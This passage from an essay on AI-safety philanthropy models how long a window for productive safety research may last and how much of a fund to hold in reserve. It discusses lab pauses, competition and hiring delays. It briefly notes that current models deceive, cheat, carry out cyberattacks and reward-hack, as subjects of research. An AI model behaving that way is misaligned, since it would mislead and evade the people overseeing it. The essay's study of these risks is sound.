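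A funder who gives 10% weight to Yudkowsky's view and the rest to approximate continuity should put the overall probability at about 22%. Doubling either that weight or J raises the probability to about 30%. There is some reason to consider the higher J. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, someone who appears to be the philosopher William MacAskill gives a probability of 10% to 20% to very large software explosions, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. Such an explosion needn't involve a discontinuity, but it could shorten the window to a few days, which would be no more useful to a foundation than having no window.

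All of these inputs are judgments, so a range of 15% to 35% is easier to defend than a single number. The range applies only to questions that researchers cannot yet study, such as how to detect deception by a system more capable than its overseers. The window is already open for reward hacking and other problems that researchers can study now, so a jump could only end it early.

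## How deployment pressure and spending delays shorten the usable window

So far, the window has been a calendar window, the same for every funder. A funder's usable window is shorter, because it begins only once its money has put researchers to work on suitable systems:

usable window = calendar window − start-up delay

If the delay is longer than the calendar window, the usable window is zero. If the calendar window is six months and the delay is four, the funder has two usable months. The funder would gain a third if the first dangerous system arrived a month later or if the delay were a month shorter. Developers and governments control most of the calendar window, but the funder controls much of the delay.

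### How long a leading developer can wait

Competition can shorten the calendar window, because a developer that spends longer on testing gives its rivals time to catch up. It can also lengthen the delay before outsiders can examine a new model. A company can use the model internally for months first, including to build the next one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three hope to gain. In the model, racing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Racing also makes catastrophe more likely, mainly because the labs want to beat each other to the prize. Eliminating that contest removes more than 90% of the added risk.

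A takeoff of 69 months would be nearly four times as long as the one in Gan's 18-month example, but the window would less than double. If the rule held capability research to a constant, smaller share of computing power, crossing the middle half of the capability range on the example's path would take about 10.6 months, up from 6.0. Even a much deeper constant cut couldn't stretch that past about 10.9 months, because computing power would still double every six months.

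Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company can use those chips to serve customers during a pause, but its investors are paying for rapid progress.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The commitment is therefore weakest when the race is close and the company is most tempted to hurry.

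If the leading company stops all work, it delays the first dangerous system only until a rival builds one. The calendar window therefore grows by the length of the pause or by the nearest rival's lag, whichever is shorter. For example, if the leader stops for six months and its nearest rival is two months behind, the window grows by two months and the leader loses first place.

The size of the lag depends on who is slowing down. In a November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. That lead gives a US company time to wait only if its American rivals wait too.

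A leader could stop for longer than this lead suggests, because its rivals learn from its work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American companies discovered. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar figure. It puts China six or seven months behind, and says the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow the US so closely.

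*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses "catch-up time" for how many months a leader could halt and still be ahead. It adds that a follower also creates hazards, and handles them with whatever safety knowledge it has. A leader that spends a year on careful research may therefore still face danger from a rival that spent the year racing.

The leader also can't use the same lead again for each new model. Gan treats the lead as a limit on the total delay at every milestone, since a rival could overtake at any of them. With a limit of 12 months, a company that has fallen nine months behind its full-speed schedule on early models can add only three more months of delay for the later, more dangerous ones.

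The AI Futures Project notes that US companies can't yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so China might steal superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. Slowing capability research while rapidly improving security could therefore leave the US with a larger lead when it matters.

### What the pauses of 2026 gained

Companies slowed down in 2026 despite these pressures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in August, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to its *Path to Astra*, the hold lasted until 28 August.

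Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Competition didn't shorten the time before release here, but the delay made outside researchers without special access wait four months to study the model.

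In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

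Amodei called the six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that they would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Amodei is describing when one training run starts, while Lifland's model allows for all the research that continues in the meantime. Lifland's measure is therefore the relevant one for the calendar window.

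Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay them by about two months and by 3.5 to 5 months. (This generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.)

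The later milestone moves further than the earlier one, so the interval between them grows. Subtracting the medians gives a rough estimate of about two extra weeks under the 14-day rule and 1.5 to 3 extra months under the longer rule. The longer rule would lengthen the window, provided every leading company followed it.

An ordinary training pause helps with some research questions more than others. If researchers can already study a question on today's models, any delay before the first dangerous system gives them more time. If they need stronger models, a pause now may delay those models and the first dangerous system equally, so researchers would start later without gaining any time to work.

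Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

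His estimate of the benefit is a judgment, and he wants to keep building AI. Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The voluntary measures so far provide far less time than that. Even the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the later milestone by less than half a year. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic action alone can gain at most about a year, so two years would probably require China to slow down too.

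Getting all the American companies to slow down is already hard. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly do it alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less pessimistic because, in its model, rivals partly match one lab's slowdown, though their response depends on how the market divides the prize. The White House accord that six companies signed in September commits them to safety controls and audits, but not to a common pace.

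An explicit agreement to slow development could also be illegal without government support. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly making one, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Smaller developers object that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Together, the 2026 pauses probably lengthened the calendar window by days or weeks. Moving people into safety work may matter more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early in takeoff, without changing its capability schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule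 tested that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The risk figures are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that a company can make much better use of the window without lengthening it.

### From noticing the window to funding research

An outside funder has to notice the window, decide to spend and make grants. Its grantees must then hire people, obtain computing power and get access to suitable models.

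Funders usually learn about a new model only when its developer chooses to describe it. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can check when Anthropic planned to start training or when it actually starts. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing for its stock market listing. Amodei's essay, which made the headlines, came out on 30 November. A funder that read filings could have known about the delay five weeks earlier, from a document in which false statements carry legal risk.

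Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company to check its safety practices, could give even earlier warning. Anthropic has begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They will help a foundation notice the window only if their agreements allow them to share their findings promptly.

Once a funder has noticed the window, its own procedures may delay the decision. If its board meets every three months and the evidence arrives at a random time, the average wait for a meeting is about six weeks. The board could instead agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to release the money, and let a small group release it when that evidence arrives. That would also help with the dithering Wiblin worried about, because the board would already have decided how much to risk on a false alarm.

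Grantmakers then have to check recipients, agree on terms and transfer the money. They can do most of this early by signing conditional grants with organisations they already know. This is harder with new organisations, because grantmakers can't sign a contract with a team that hasn't formed yet.

Hiring is likely to be slow when many employers want the same people. AI companies can move their own engineers into safety work, as Anthropic did, while a non-profit has to persuade people to leave other jobs. A funder could pay organisations to keep somewhat more staff than they currently need, but this would spend part of the reserve before the window opens.

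Computing power may be scarce as well. Gan cites an Anthropic filing in which the company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity. A foundation that first tries to buy capacity during the window would compete with companies that signed contracts years earlier. It could instead reserve capacity early, perhaps with the right to resell what it doesn't need.

Regulation could solve part of this problem. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, 25% in its example, to safety research they publish, or to donate that share to outside safety non-profits. The project would start at about 5% because researchers can't always separate safety work from capability work. Requiring publication would discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research, since competitors would get the results for free.

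Access to the strongest models is the hardest thing for a funder to prepare for, because money may not buy it. A researcher studying how a model answers questions needs only a customer account. Someone looking for hidden aims may need access to the model's internal workings, and someone studying how those aims developed may need its training records. Companies have commercial reasons to protect both. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the admission of evaluators but says that AI companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A foundation's grantees shouldn't expect full access if evaluators who were publicly promised it don't get it.

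Open models are a partial substitute. David Bellamy, a researcher at a developer of open-source AI tools, told reporters in a story carried by WKAR that the developer's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that gap is typical, a team that relies on open models to examine internal workings loses the first six months of the window, which is half of a 12-month window and all of a 6-month one.

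Longer safety testing before release could shorten the window for outside researchers. ChinaTalk points out that capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside a company while it holds a model back. It argues that such holds could help preserve the US lead by depriving Chinese developers of new models to learn from. But they would also deprive independent safety researchers of those models. A six-month hold would use up a six-month window for anyone who had to wait for release, so rules that delay release should give outside researchers access during the delay.

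The durations below are invented, but they show how much preparation could matter.

| Step | Months if unprepared | Months if prepared | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 1 | Read filings and evaluators' reports |
| Deciding | 3 | 0.5 | Agree on a trigger and delegate authority |
| Granting | 2 | 0 | Sign conditional grants |
| Hiring | 5 | 1 | Keep a core team employed |
| Computing power | 3 | 0.5 | Book capacity |
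| Model access | 4 | 2 | Negotiate agreements with developers |

The first three steps happen in order, and the others can happen at the same time, so only the longest of the others adds to the total. The unprepared funder needs 2 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 12 months, while the prepared one needs 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 3.5. In a six-month window, the prepared funder has 2.5 months of research and the unprepared one has none. In a two-year window, the prepared funder has 20.5 months and the unprepared one has 12.

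Faster hiring would not help the prepared funder, because its team would still be waiting for access. Cutting that wait from two months to one would increase its usable time in a six-month window from 2.5 months to 3.5, or by 40%. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gains two or three days. A foundation could plausibly gain more usable time by improving its own arrangements than any company has so far gained by pausing.

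This still leaves out the time between a finding and its adoption. If developers need a month to test a new safety measure and build it into their systems, research that finishes in the last month of the window arrives too late to protect the first dangerous system.

### Whether AI labour removes the hiring delay

A funder can rent AI agents almost immediately, without waiting for people to leave other jobs. This could remove most of the hiring delay for work with a clear measure of success, which the agents did well in the earlier experiments.

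Open-ended research still needs experienced people to supervise the agents. Suppose a grantee has five experienced researchers who can each properly supervise ten agents. Money for 50 agents buys useful work, but money for another 500 buys mostly unchecked output until the grantee finds more supervisors. Grantees then need to hire fewer people, but more senior ones, who are probably harder to find at short notice.

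This suggests hiring the supervisors before the window opens and buying AI labour later. In the meantime, the supervisors could work with weaker agents, build tests and learn where automated research goes wrong. They could also keep their drafts, failed ideas and review notes, which might later help AI systems imitate their judgment.

Renting agents doesn't solve the access problem and may make it more important. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own staff, outside researchers have to study weaker models and use weaker agents to do it. The effect of any slowdown therefore depends on which work it exempts and who has access. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to alignment, security and safety work, so its safety researchers can use a new model before its capability researchers do. A 60-to-90-day rule with the same exemption would give safety researchers a head start of two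 or three months, which outsiders would share if they had access.

The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month lag on models used for AI research could help independent researchers even without special access. Companies would probably release many models to the public before using them to build successors. Independent researchers would then have AI labour at least as good as the labour speeding up capability research, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when companies use models internally first.

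### How much other people's money reduces the value of a late grant

By the time a foundation's money is producing research, AI companies and governments may be spending far more. If Anthropic eventually spent 1% of its $517 billion in reported computing commitments on safety, that would be about $5.2 billion, more than fifty times the size of a $100 million fund.

A company can also move money faster than a foundation can. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A lab in that position could expand safety research quickly by reassigning computing power it already has.

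Spending could rise steeply even without a change of policy. Gan's reference lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety throughout takeoff, so the computing power for safety research grows eightfold along with the total. If we treat computing power as a stand-in for all safety spending and use an exponent of 0.5, the value of an extra dollar falls to about 35% of what it was. With a productivity multiplier of 3, a late dollar would then achieve only about 1.06 times as much as an early one.

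If the lab also raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, its safety computing power would grow fortyfold. The same multiplier would then be about 0.47, so a donor who waited would lose more than half of the money's value.

Companies may not spend this much. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. As OpenAI bought more chips, the promised amount became a smaller share of the total. Safety research also competes with customers for computing power, and that competition could intensify as models become more useful.

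The field could also become crowded with new donors. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. That money belongs to the company, but the listing also lets shareholders, including employees, eventually sell their shares. Some may give part of the proceeds to AI safety. If much of this money arrives over the next few years, a foundation that already has cash can pay for research now, before those donors can.

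How much a late grant adds also depends on whether it replaces someone else's spending. If a company would have paid for 80% of a project anyway and spends the savings on something other than safety research, a donor's dollar adds only 20 cents of safety research. Companies are likely to pay for work that protects their own products and secrets. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities, and no donor needed to pay for that. The Hugging Face incident gave other developers stronger commercial reasons to do similar work.

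The best reply is that companies will still neglect research that has no commercial use. Customers don't pay for ways to verify an international treaty or find faults they never notice. Regulation may not fill the gap. The AI Futures Project concedes that even its preferred limit on each company's risk might keep near-term danger low without encouraging enough long-run alignment research. If others' spending on a neglected question stays constant, a multiplier of 3 is still worth 3, more than six times the 0.47 in the crowded case.

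Funders should wait to pay for neglected work only if it will also become more productive inside the window. Policy advocacy probably won't, and hardware for verifying how countries use their chips takes time to build and install, so funders should pay for both early. Late money would be better spent checking automated alignment research for errors that its developer has little incentive to find. AI agents could do much of the checking, and there won't be much of this research to check until the window opens.

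## How the best spending path changes with the window's length

A foundation that has found research worth waiting for still has to decide how much of its money to hold back for it. The model below uses invented numbers, so it is only an illustration, but it shows whether that amount rises or falls as the window gets shorter, and roughly by how much.

The foundation has M dollars to spend over the T years before the window opens and the W years inside it. Spending x dollars a year produces x^n units of research a year before the window and k·x^n inside it, where n is the exponent for diminishing returns and k is the productivity multiplier. Because returns diminish, the foundation does best to spend at a steady rate within each period. The yearly rates are a before the window and b inside it.

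An extra dollar buys n·a^(n−1) units of research before the window and k·n·b^(n−1) inside it. If one of these were larger, the foundation could gain by moving a dollar into that period. On the best path they are therefore equal, which gives

b / a = k^(1/(1−n))

Total spending, a·T + b·W, has to equal M. The share of the fund that belongs in the reserve is then

W·k^(1/(1−n)) / (T + W·k^(1/(1−n)))

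Suppose the window is four years away, k is 5 and n is 0.3, so that ten times the money buys only twice the research. The best rate inside the window is then about ten times the rate before it. The table shows the result for a fund of $100 million that earns no interest, along with the share for a multiplier of 2. (Those two multipliers are the ends of the range judged most plausible earlier, before any crowding by other funders.)

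| Length of the window | Reserve if k = 5 | Yearly spending before the window if k = 5 | Reserve if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 83% | $4.2 million | 57% |
| 1 year | 71% | $7.2 million | 40% |
| 6 months | 55% | $11.1 million | 25% |
| 1 month | 17% | $20.7 million | 5% |

The reserve shrinks proportionally less than the window. Cutting the window by three quarters, from two years to six months, reduces the reserve by only about a third, because the foundation responds partly by spending faster. When the window is very short, spending faster no longer works, and most of the money should be spent in the years before the window opens.

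The exact share matters less than one might think from the table. If the window lasts a year, a foundation that ignores it and spends $20 million a year for five years produces only 12% less research than one on the best path. A foundation loses about 13% of the research it could have had if it prepares for a one-year window and gets a one-month window, and about 14% if it prepares for one month and gets a year. (Both figures assume that it sees how long the window will be and spends the whole reserve in time.) It loses much more, 31%, if it prepares for a one-year window and none comes.

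The model also assumes that further research gets more expensive because of the foundation's own spending. That fits a large funder with its own grantees. A donor who supplies 1% of the field's money barely affects returns, so its own n is close to 1. It should save nearly everything if k is still above 1 after allowing for what everyone else will spend, and nearly nothing if k is below 1.

### When time matters more than money

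A reserve of m dollars, spent evenly over the window, produces

k·W^(1−n)·m^n

With n at 0.3, halving the window cuts this by about 38%, while halving the reserve cuts it by only 19%. The foundation would need about five times as much money to make up for losing half the window. A funder that already has a large reserve therefore gains much more from an extra month than from another grant.

The contrast becomes sharper if returns inside the window diminish faster than they do today. This could happen if only a few people understand the systems well enough to direct research on them, or if a developer gives access to only a handful of teams. As n inside the window falls towards zero, m^n approaches 1 whatever m is, and the output approaches k·W. A longer window is still valuable because it gives those few teams more time to work, but more money adds almost no output. The extreme case is research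 that has to proceed in sequence, which Ord calls serial depth.

A lower n inside the window greatly reduces the best reserve. If n stays at 0.3 before the window and k is 5 at a spending rate of $10 million a year, the best reserve for a one-year window falls from 71% of the fund to 28% when n inside the window is 0.1, and to 3% when it is 0.01. The spending rate has to be specified because the multiplier k varies with it when n differs between the two periods.

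Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to expect either extreme. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, it will be hard to find uses for tens of billions of dollars, because new projects and new researchers take time to get started. But once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it likes without searching for candidates, which would raise n. Forethought expects a long period with controlled, human-level AI labour to be more likely if automation comes later and takeoff is slower. If so, n rises with W, so money is easiest to use in the long windows that already favour a reserve, and a short window is worse for a saver than the table shows.

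### Interest, transfer and delay

Interest changes the best reserve only slightly. At a real return of 7% a year, it rises from 71% of today's fund to 73% for a one-year window, and from 55% to 57% for a six-month window. Spending before the window should also grow by about 10% a year instead of staying level. Even at a return of 20% a year, the best reserve would be only 75%. Over four years, the reason to keep a reserve therefore has to come from k.

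Transfer matters much more, because k depends on how well findings from both periods carry over. If half of what researchers learn during the window doesn't carry over, k falls from 5 to 2.5, and the reserve for a one-year window falls to 48%. If instead half of what they learn before the window doesn't carry over, k rises to 10 and the reserve to 87%. Poor transfer is therefore a reason to wait only if it affects earlier work more than later work. That is likely but not certain, because a system could change as much during the window as it did before the window opened.

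The model adds up research without accounting for when the danger occurs, but safety knowledge that arrives late can't protect against hazards that have already passed. Gan allows for this when comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in capability research during an 18-month takeoff, with the freed computing power going to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of early knowledge also fades by the end, the best start moves to about month nine, and waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. These figures concern a lab's computing power in an invented scenario, so they don't apply directly to a donor's budget. But they suggest that a high multiplier alone is a weaker reason to wait than the table implies, at least if some of the hazard arrives early.

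W in the formula should always be the usable length of the window, which is what remains after subtracting the time a foundation needs to turn money into research. With a three-month delay, a six-month window leaves three usable months, and the best reserve falls from 55% to about 38%. With the same delay and a three-month window, the foundation should hold no reserve. An unprepared foundation should therefore save less than a prepared one facing the same window.

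The choice is more complicated if early research makes later research better. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* suspects that people will be wiser in a year mainly because they will have learned from what they did in the meantime, and that spending more now means learning more. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a research agenda that is far from complete when capable AI arrives can be handed to AI-assisted researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue.

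In the limiting case, the field's total achievement is the product of its early and late research. The best plan is then to save half the fund, because k and the window's length multiply the result without changing the best split. Reality is presumably somewhere between the sum and the product. For a one-year window with k at 5, moving from the sum towards the product lowers the best reserve from 71% towards 50%. For a one-month window, it raises the reserve from 17% towards 50%. I think this is a defect of the limiting case, since nobody should save half a fund for one month.

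### When the window may never open

Suppose there is a 50% chance of no usable window, rather than a certain window as assumed so far. If the value of research is linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the foundation can multiply k by the chance that the window exists. This cuts k from 5 to 2.5 and lowers the reserve for a one-year window from 71% to about 48%. With the earlier estimate of a 15% to 35% chance of no usable window, the reserve is between 57% and 66%.

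Ord's *Broad Timelines* applies the same discount to long projects. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value, so it may still be worth writing. For a reserve, the discount is too large in one respect. If the window doesn't open because AI progress stalls, the money can still pay for ordinary research later.

The opening date is uncertain too. Suppose the window is equally likely to open in any month, with an average wait of four years. Until the window opens, the foundation should spend a fixed fraction of its remaining money each year. With k at 5, that fraction is about 4% if the window will last two years, 7% for one year, 12% for six months and 24% for one month. If dangerous systems will arrive with no window at all, the fraction is 36%.

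Once the window is open, nobody will know exactly when it will close. Suppose it closes at a constant hazard of one a year, so that it lasts a year on average but might end next week. A dollar set aside for time t buys anything only if the window is still open then, which has probability e^(−t). The best rate of spending therefore falls over time, in proportion to

e^(−t/(1−n))

With n at 0.3, a foundation should spend half its reserve in about six months. A foundation with $70 million would start by spending at a rate of $100 million a year and would have about $17 million left after twelve months if the window lasted that long. Spreading the money evenly over the year the window is expected to last would produce about 19% less research on average.

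Following the best path still means that, on average, 41% of the reserve is unspent when the window closes. That would look like failure to a board reviewing the decision afterwards, but spending faster would have run into diminishing returns. An uncertain window that averages a year turns out to be worth the same as a certain one of 0.7 years, so the best reserve is 64% of the fund instead of 71%. (The calculation treats money left over at closing as worthless. If research can still reduce the hazard after the first dangerous system exists, the foundation can afford to go somewhat slower.)

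Gan finds a separate reason to spend early in the dangerous period. Safety knowledge bought early protects against more of the hazard still to come, and this outweighs the benefit of waiting unless safety research quickly becomes more productive.

Uncertainty about the window's length does less damage if the foundation can resolve it when the window opens. In the earlier example, the window is equally likely to last 3 or 24 months. If the foundation learns which at that point, the best reserve is the same as for a window known to last about 12 months, close to the 13.5-month average. Planning for the average would make the reserve about the right size but leave the foundation badly prepared to spend it if the window lasted only 3 months.

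### An S-shaped chance of success

A little safety research might barely raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a moderate amount might raise it a lot, and further research might again add little. That chance would then follow an S-shaped curve as the amount of research grows.

If the window's length is known, the S-shaped relation between research and the chance of success doesn't change the best path, because the path that produces the most research also gives the best chance of success. The S-shape matters when the foundation has to choose which future to prepare for. Suppose the whole fund could buy 100 units of research before the window. With a one-year window and k at 5, the best path produces 240 units. If the S is as steep as possible, success requires some fixed amount of research.

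If success takes 95 units, the foundation can reach it with early spending alone, so it should save no more than 16% of its fund. It will then succeed whether or not the window opens. If success takes 230 units, no plan works without the window, so the foundation should save between 41% and 93%. The 48% reserve from the linear calculation would be a mistake if success takes 95 units, because it leaves the foundation with only 82 if the window doesn't open.

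So a funder who thinks alignment is easy should plan for the possibility that there is no window, while one who thinks it is hard should bet on a long one. Cook and Corlouer, whose model also has an S-shaped chance of success, found that wealth has a similar effect. A community with ten times the money should spend a much larger fraction of it each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve right away, while a poorer one should save until it can get there. But they found that someone who expects AGI soon should only occasionally bet on it arriving later. That bet requires a low initial chance of success, steep gains within reach over the next few decades, and a low discount rate, among other conditions.

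The argument for gambling is easy to misuse because nobody knows where the steep part of the S-curve is, and averaging over many possible positions produces a much more gradual curve. Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from this averaging.

### Giving more weight to early danger

Suppose no one can say whether making AI safe will take $10 million or $10 billion. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, each tenfold increase in total spending adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra dollar is then worth an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total that everyone will have spent before the danger arrives. Cotton-Barratt uses this to compare work on AI that arrives early with work on AI that arrives late:

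value of early work / value of late work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (late total / early total)

His colleagues' median guesses give 3.3 in favour of the early case. Combining the lowest guesses for each factor would give 0.12, and the highest about 150.

The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If the chance of success grew with the 0.3 power of total spending instead of its logarithm, a tenfold difference in totals would contribute a factor of 5 instead of 10, and the 3.3 would fall to about 1.7. With a power of 0.5, it would fall to about 1, and the preference for early danger would vanish. In his second model, each problem attracts new work in proportion to the work already done. This model multiplies the ratio of probabilities (0.22) by 3, because the late problem had already received about three times as much work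 as the early one. The factor of 3 favours the early case, but the result, 0.66, is still below 1 because that case is so much less likely.

In the early-danger case, dangerous systems arrive before the reserve is ready to spend, so only research the foundation has already paid for helps. There is less research than if the reserve had been spent, so each unit is worth more. With an even chance of no window, the best reserve was 48% when each unit of research had the same value. If value instead rises with the logarithm of total research, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the best reserve falls to about 30%.

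His assumption that later dangers will attract far more money looks sound. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the nonprofit funding platform Manifund, put safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicted that billions in AI company shares would become available soon. With that money alone, a danger that arrives later could attract ten times as much funding as one that arrives now.

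A post on the blog Multiplier applies similar weights to a forecast of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. The forecast, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. The post counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. After weighting, 44% of the importance falls before 2029 and 13% after 2036. The weights are crudely adapted from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey and, according to the post, may be totally wrong.

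Forethought disputes the general conclusion, arguing that a later arrival gives people time to build up money, researchers and understanding. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated around 2035 than if it is automated by the end of 2027, largely because a hurried transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Dividing Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 by 1.3 to 1.5 to account for this leaves between 2.2 and 2.5, which weakens his argument without reversing it. Forethought's stronger point is that the best timing depends on who is acting, since experienced researchers can start on early dangers today, while a funder with a great deal of money may be unable to spend it effectively before 2028.

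That is a good reason for a very large funder not to spend all its money, but a poor reason to hold back money that good grantees could use now. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at AI arriving early tends to remain useful if it arrives late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If so, overspending on the early case does less harm than overspending on the late one.

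### When to release the reserve

On the best path for a one-year window, 71% of all the research comes from the reserve, so a foundation that misses the window loses that share of what it could have achieved. Spending the whole reserve on a false alarm is nearly as bad, because the money buys research at pre-window productivity and is gone when the real window opens.

A partial release is much safer. The table gives total research as a percentage of the best possible total. The false alarm comes in one of the four years before the real window. The foundation recognises the real window when it comes, and takes a year to spend whatever money it releases.

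| Response to a signal | The window is open | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 36 |
| Release half | 87 | 92 |
| Release nothing | 29 | 100 |

Diminishing returns explain the middle row. Half the reserve buys most of the benefit that the whole would, so releasing half gives up little if the window is real, and if it isn't, the remaining half can still buy most of that benefit later. Releasing half beats releasing nothing when the chance that the signal is right exceeds about 13%, and it beats releasing everything until that chance reaches about 81%. The foundation that Rob Wiblin imagined, hesitating over a possible $10 billion false alarm, could have released the money in two steps instead of treating it as a single decision.

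The best signal is a direct measure of whether research has become more productive, since that is the reason for waiting. A foundation could repeat the trial by Kirgis and colleagues every three months, using the latest agents and new questions about safety. Twenty questions at $3,000 of model use each would cost $60,000 a round, plus computing power and the graders' time. The foundation could agree beforehand to release half the reserve when the graders accept a given share of the papers, and the rest when the next round confirms the result. General capability scores are less useful because a system can get better at many things without getting better at safety research.

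The foundation should spend faster when signs of danger appear. If a developer reports that it can no longer rule out some catastrophic capability, the foundation should raise its estimate of the closing hazard. If that estimate rises from one a year to two, the foundation should spend half the reserve in about three months.

Either signal may not be clear. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's report suggested that there might be unambiguous signposts on the way to superhuman AI, but the steady trends of 2025 and 2026 would look much the same in the early months of a takeoff. Cook and Corlouer estimated that a clear warning would raise their measure of expected success by 36% if funders could spend 10% of their money in the six months after it, and by 56% if they could spend 20% over a year. They also found that having an alarm raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so the prospect of a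 warning is not by itself a reason to save money.

### If the window is already open

For a funder already inside the window, T is zero and the whole fund is the reserve. The higher productivity that justified waiting has arrived, and all that further waiting can offer is another improvement. If productivity grows at a rate q, investments return g and the window closes at a hazard h, the best rate of spending changes in proportion to

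e^((q + g − h)·t/(1−n))

Spending should rise over time only if q + g, the return on money plus the growth rate of research productivity, is greater than h, the hazard of the window closing. If the hazard is one a year, so the window is expected to last one year, and money earns 7%, research would have to become about 2.5 times as productive every year to justify holding money back. If the window is expected to last four years, productivity would have to grow by only about 20% a year. This favors spending early unless the window is long or research is improving very fast.

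Some donors already act on this view. *Donating 80 while it still counts* describes a couple who had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%, because they believed they were in a critical window for preventing disaster from very powerful AI. They also expected people who had made money in the AI boom to start giving soon, and thought that spending now could help build the organisations to use those donations.

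For most foundations, the window is open for some research questions and closed for others. Suppose a foundation cares equally about two questions, each with its own researchers. Work on the first is already five times as productive as it once was and will stay so for the next five years. Work on the second will become five times as productive only in the fifth year. With n at 0.3, the foundation should spend 78% of its fund on the first question at a steady rate, spend 6% on early work on the second, and save 16% for the second question's window.

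The foundation would still hold 31% of its fund at the end of year four, including the money set aside for the first question's final year, compared with 71% if the second question were the only one. The length of the future window still matters to that 16%. But if half of a funder's questions are already open, applying the one-window formula to its whole budget would lead it to save more than twice as much as it should.

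## What published models say about when to spend

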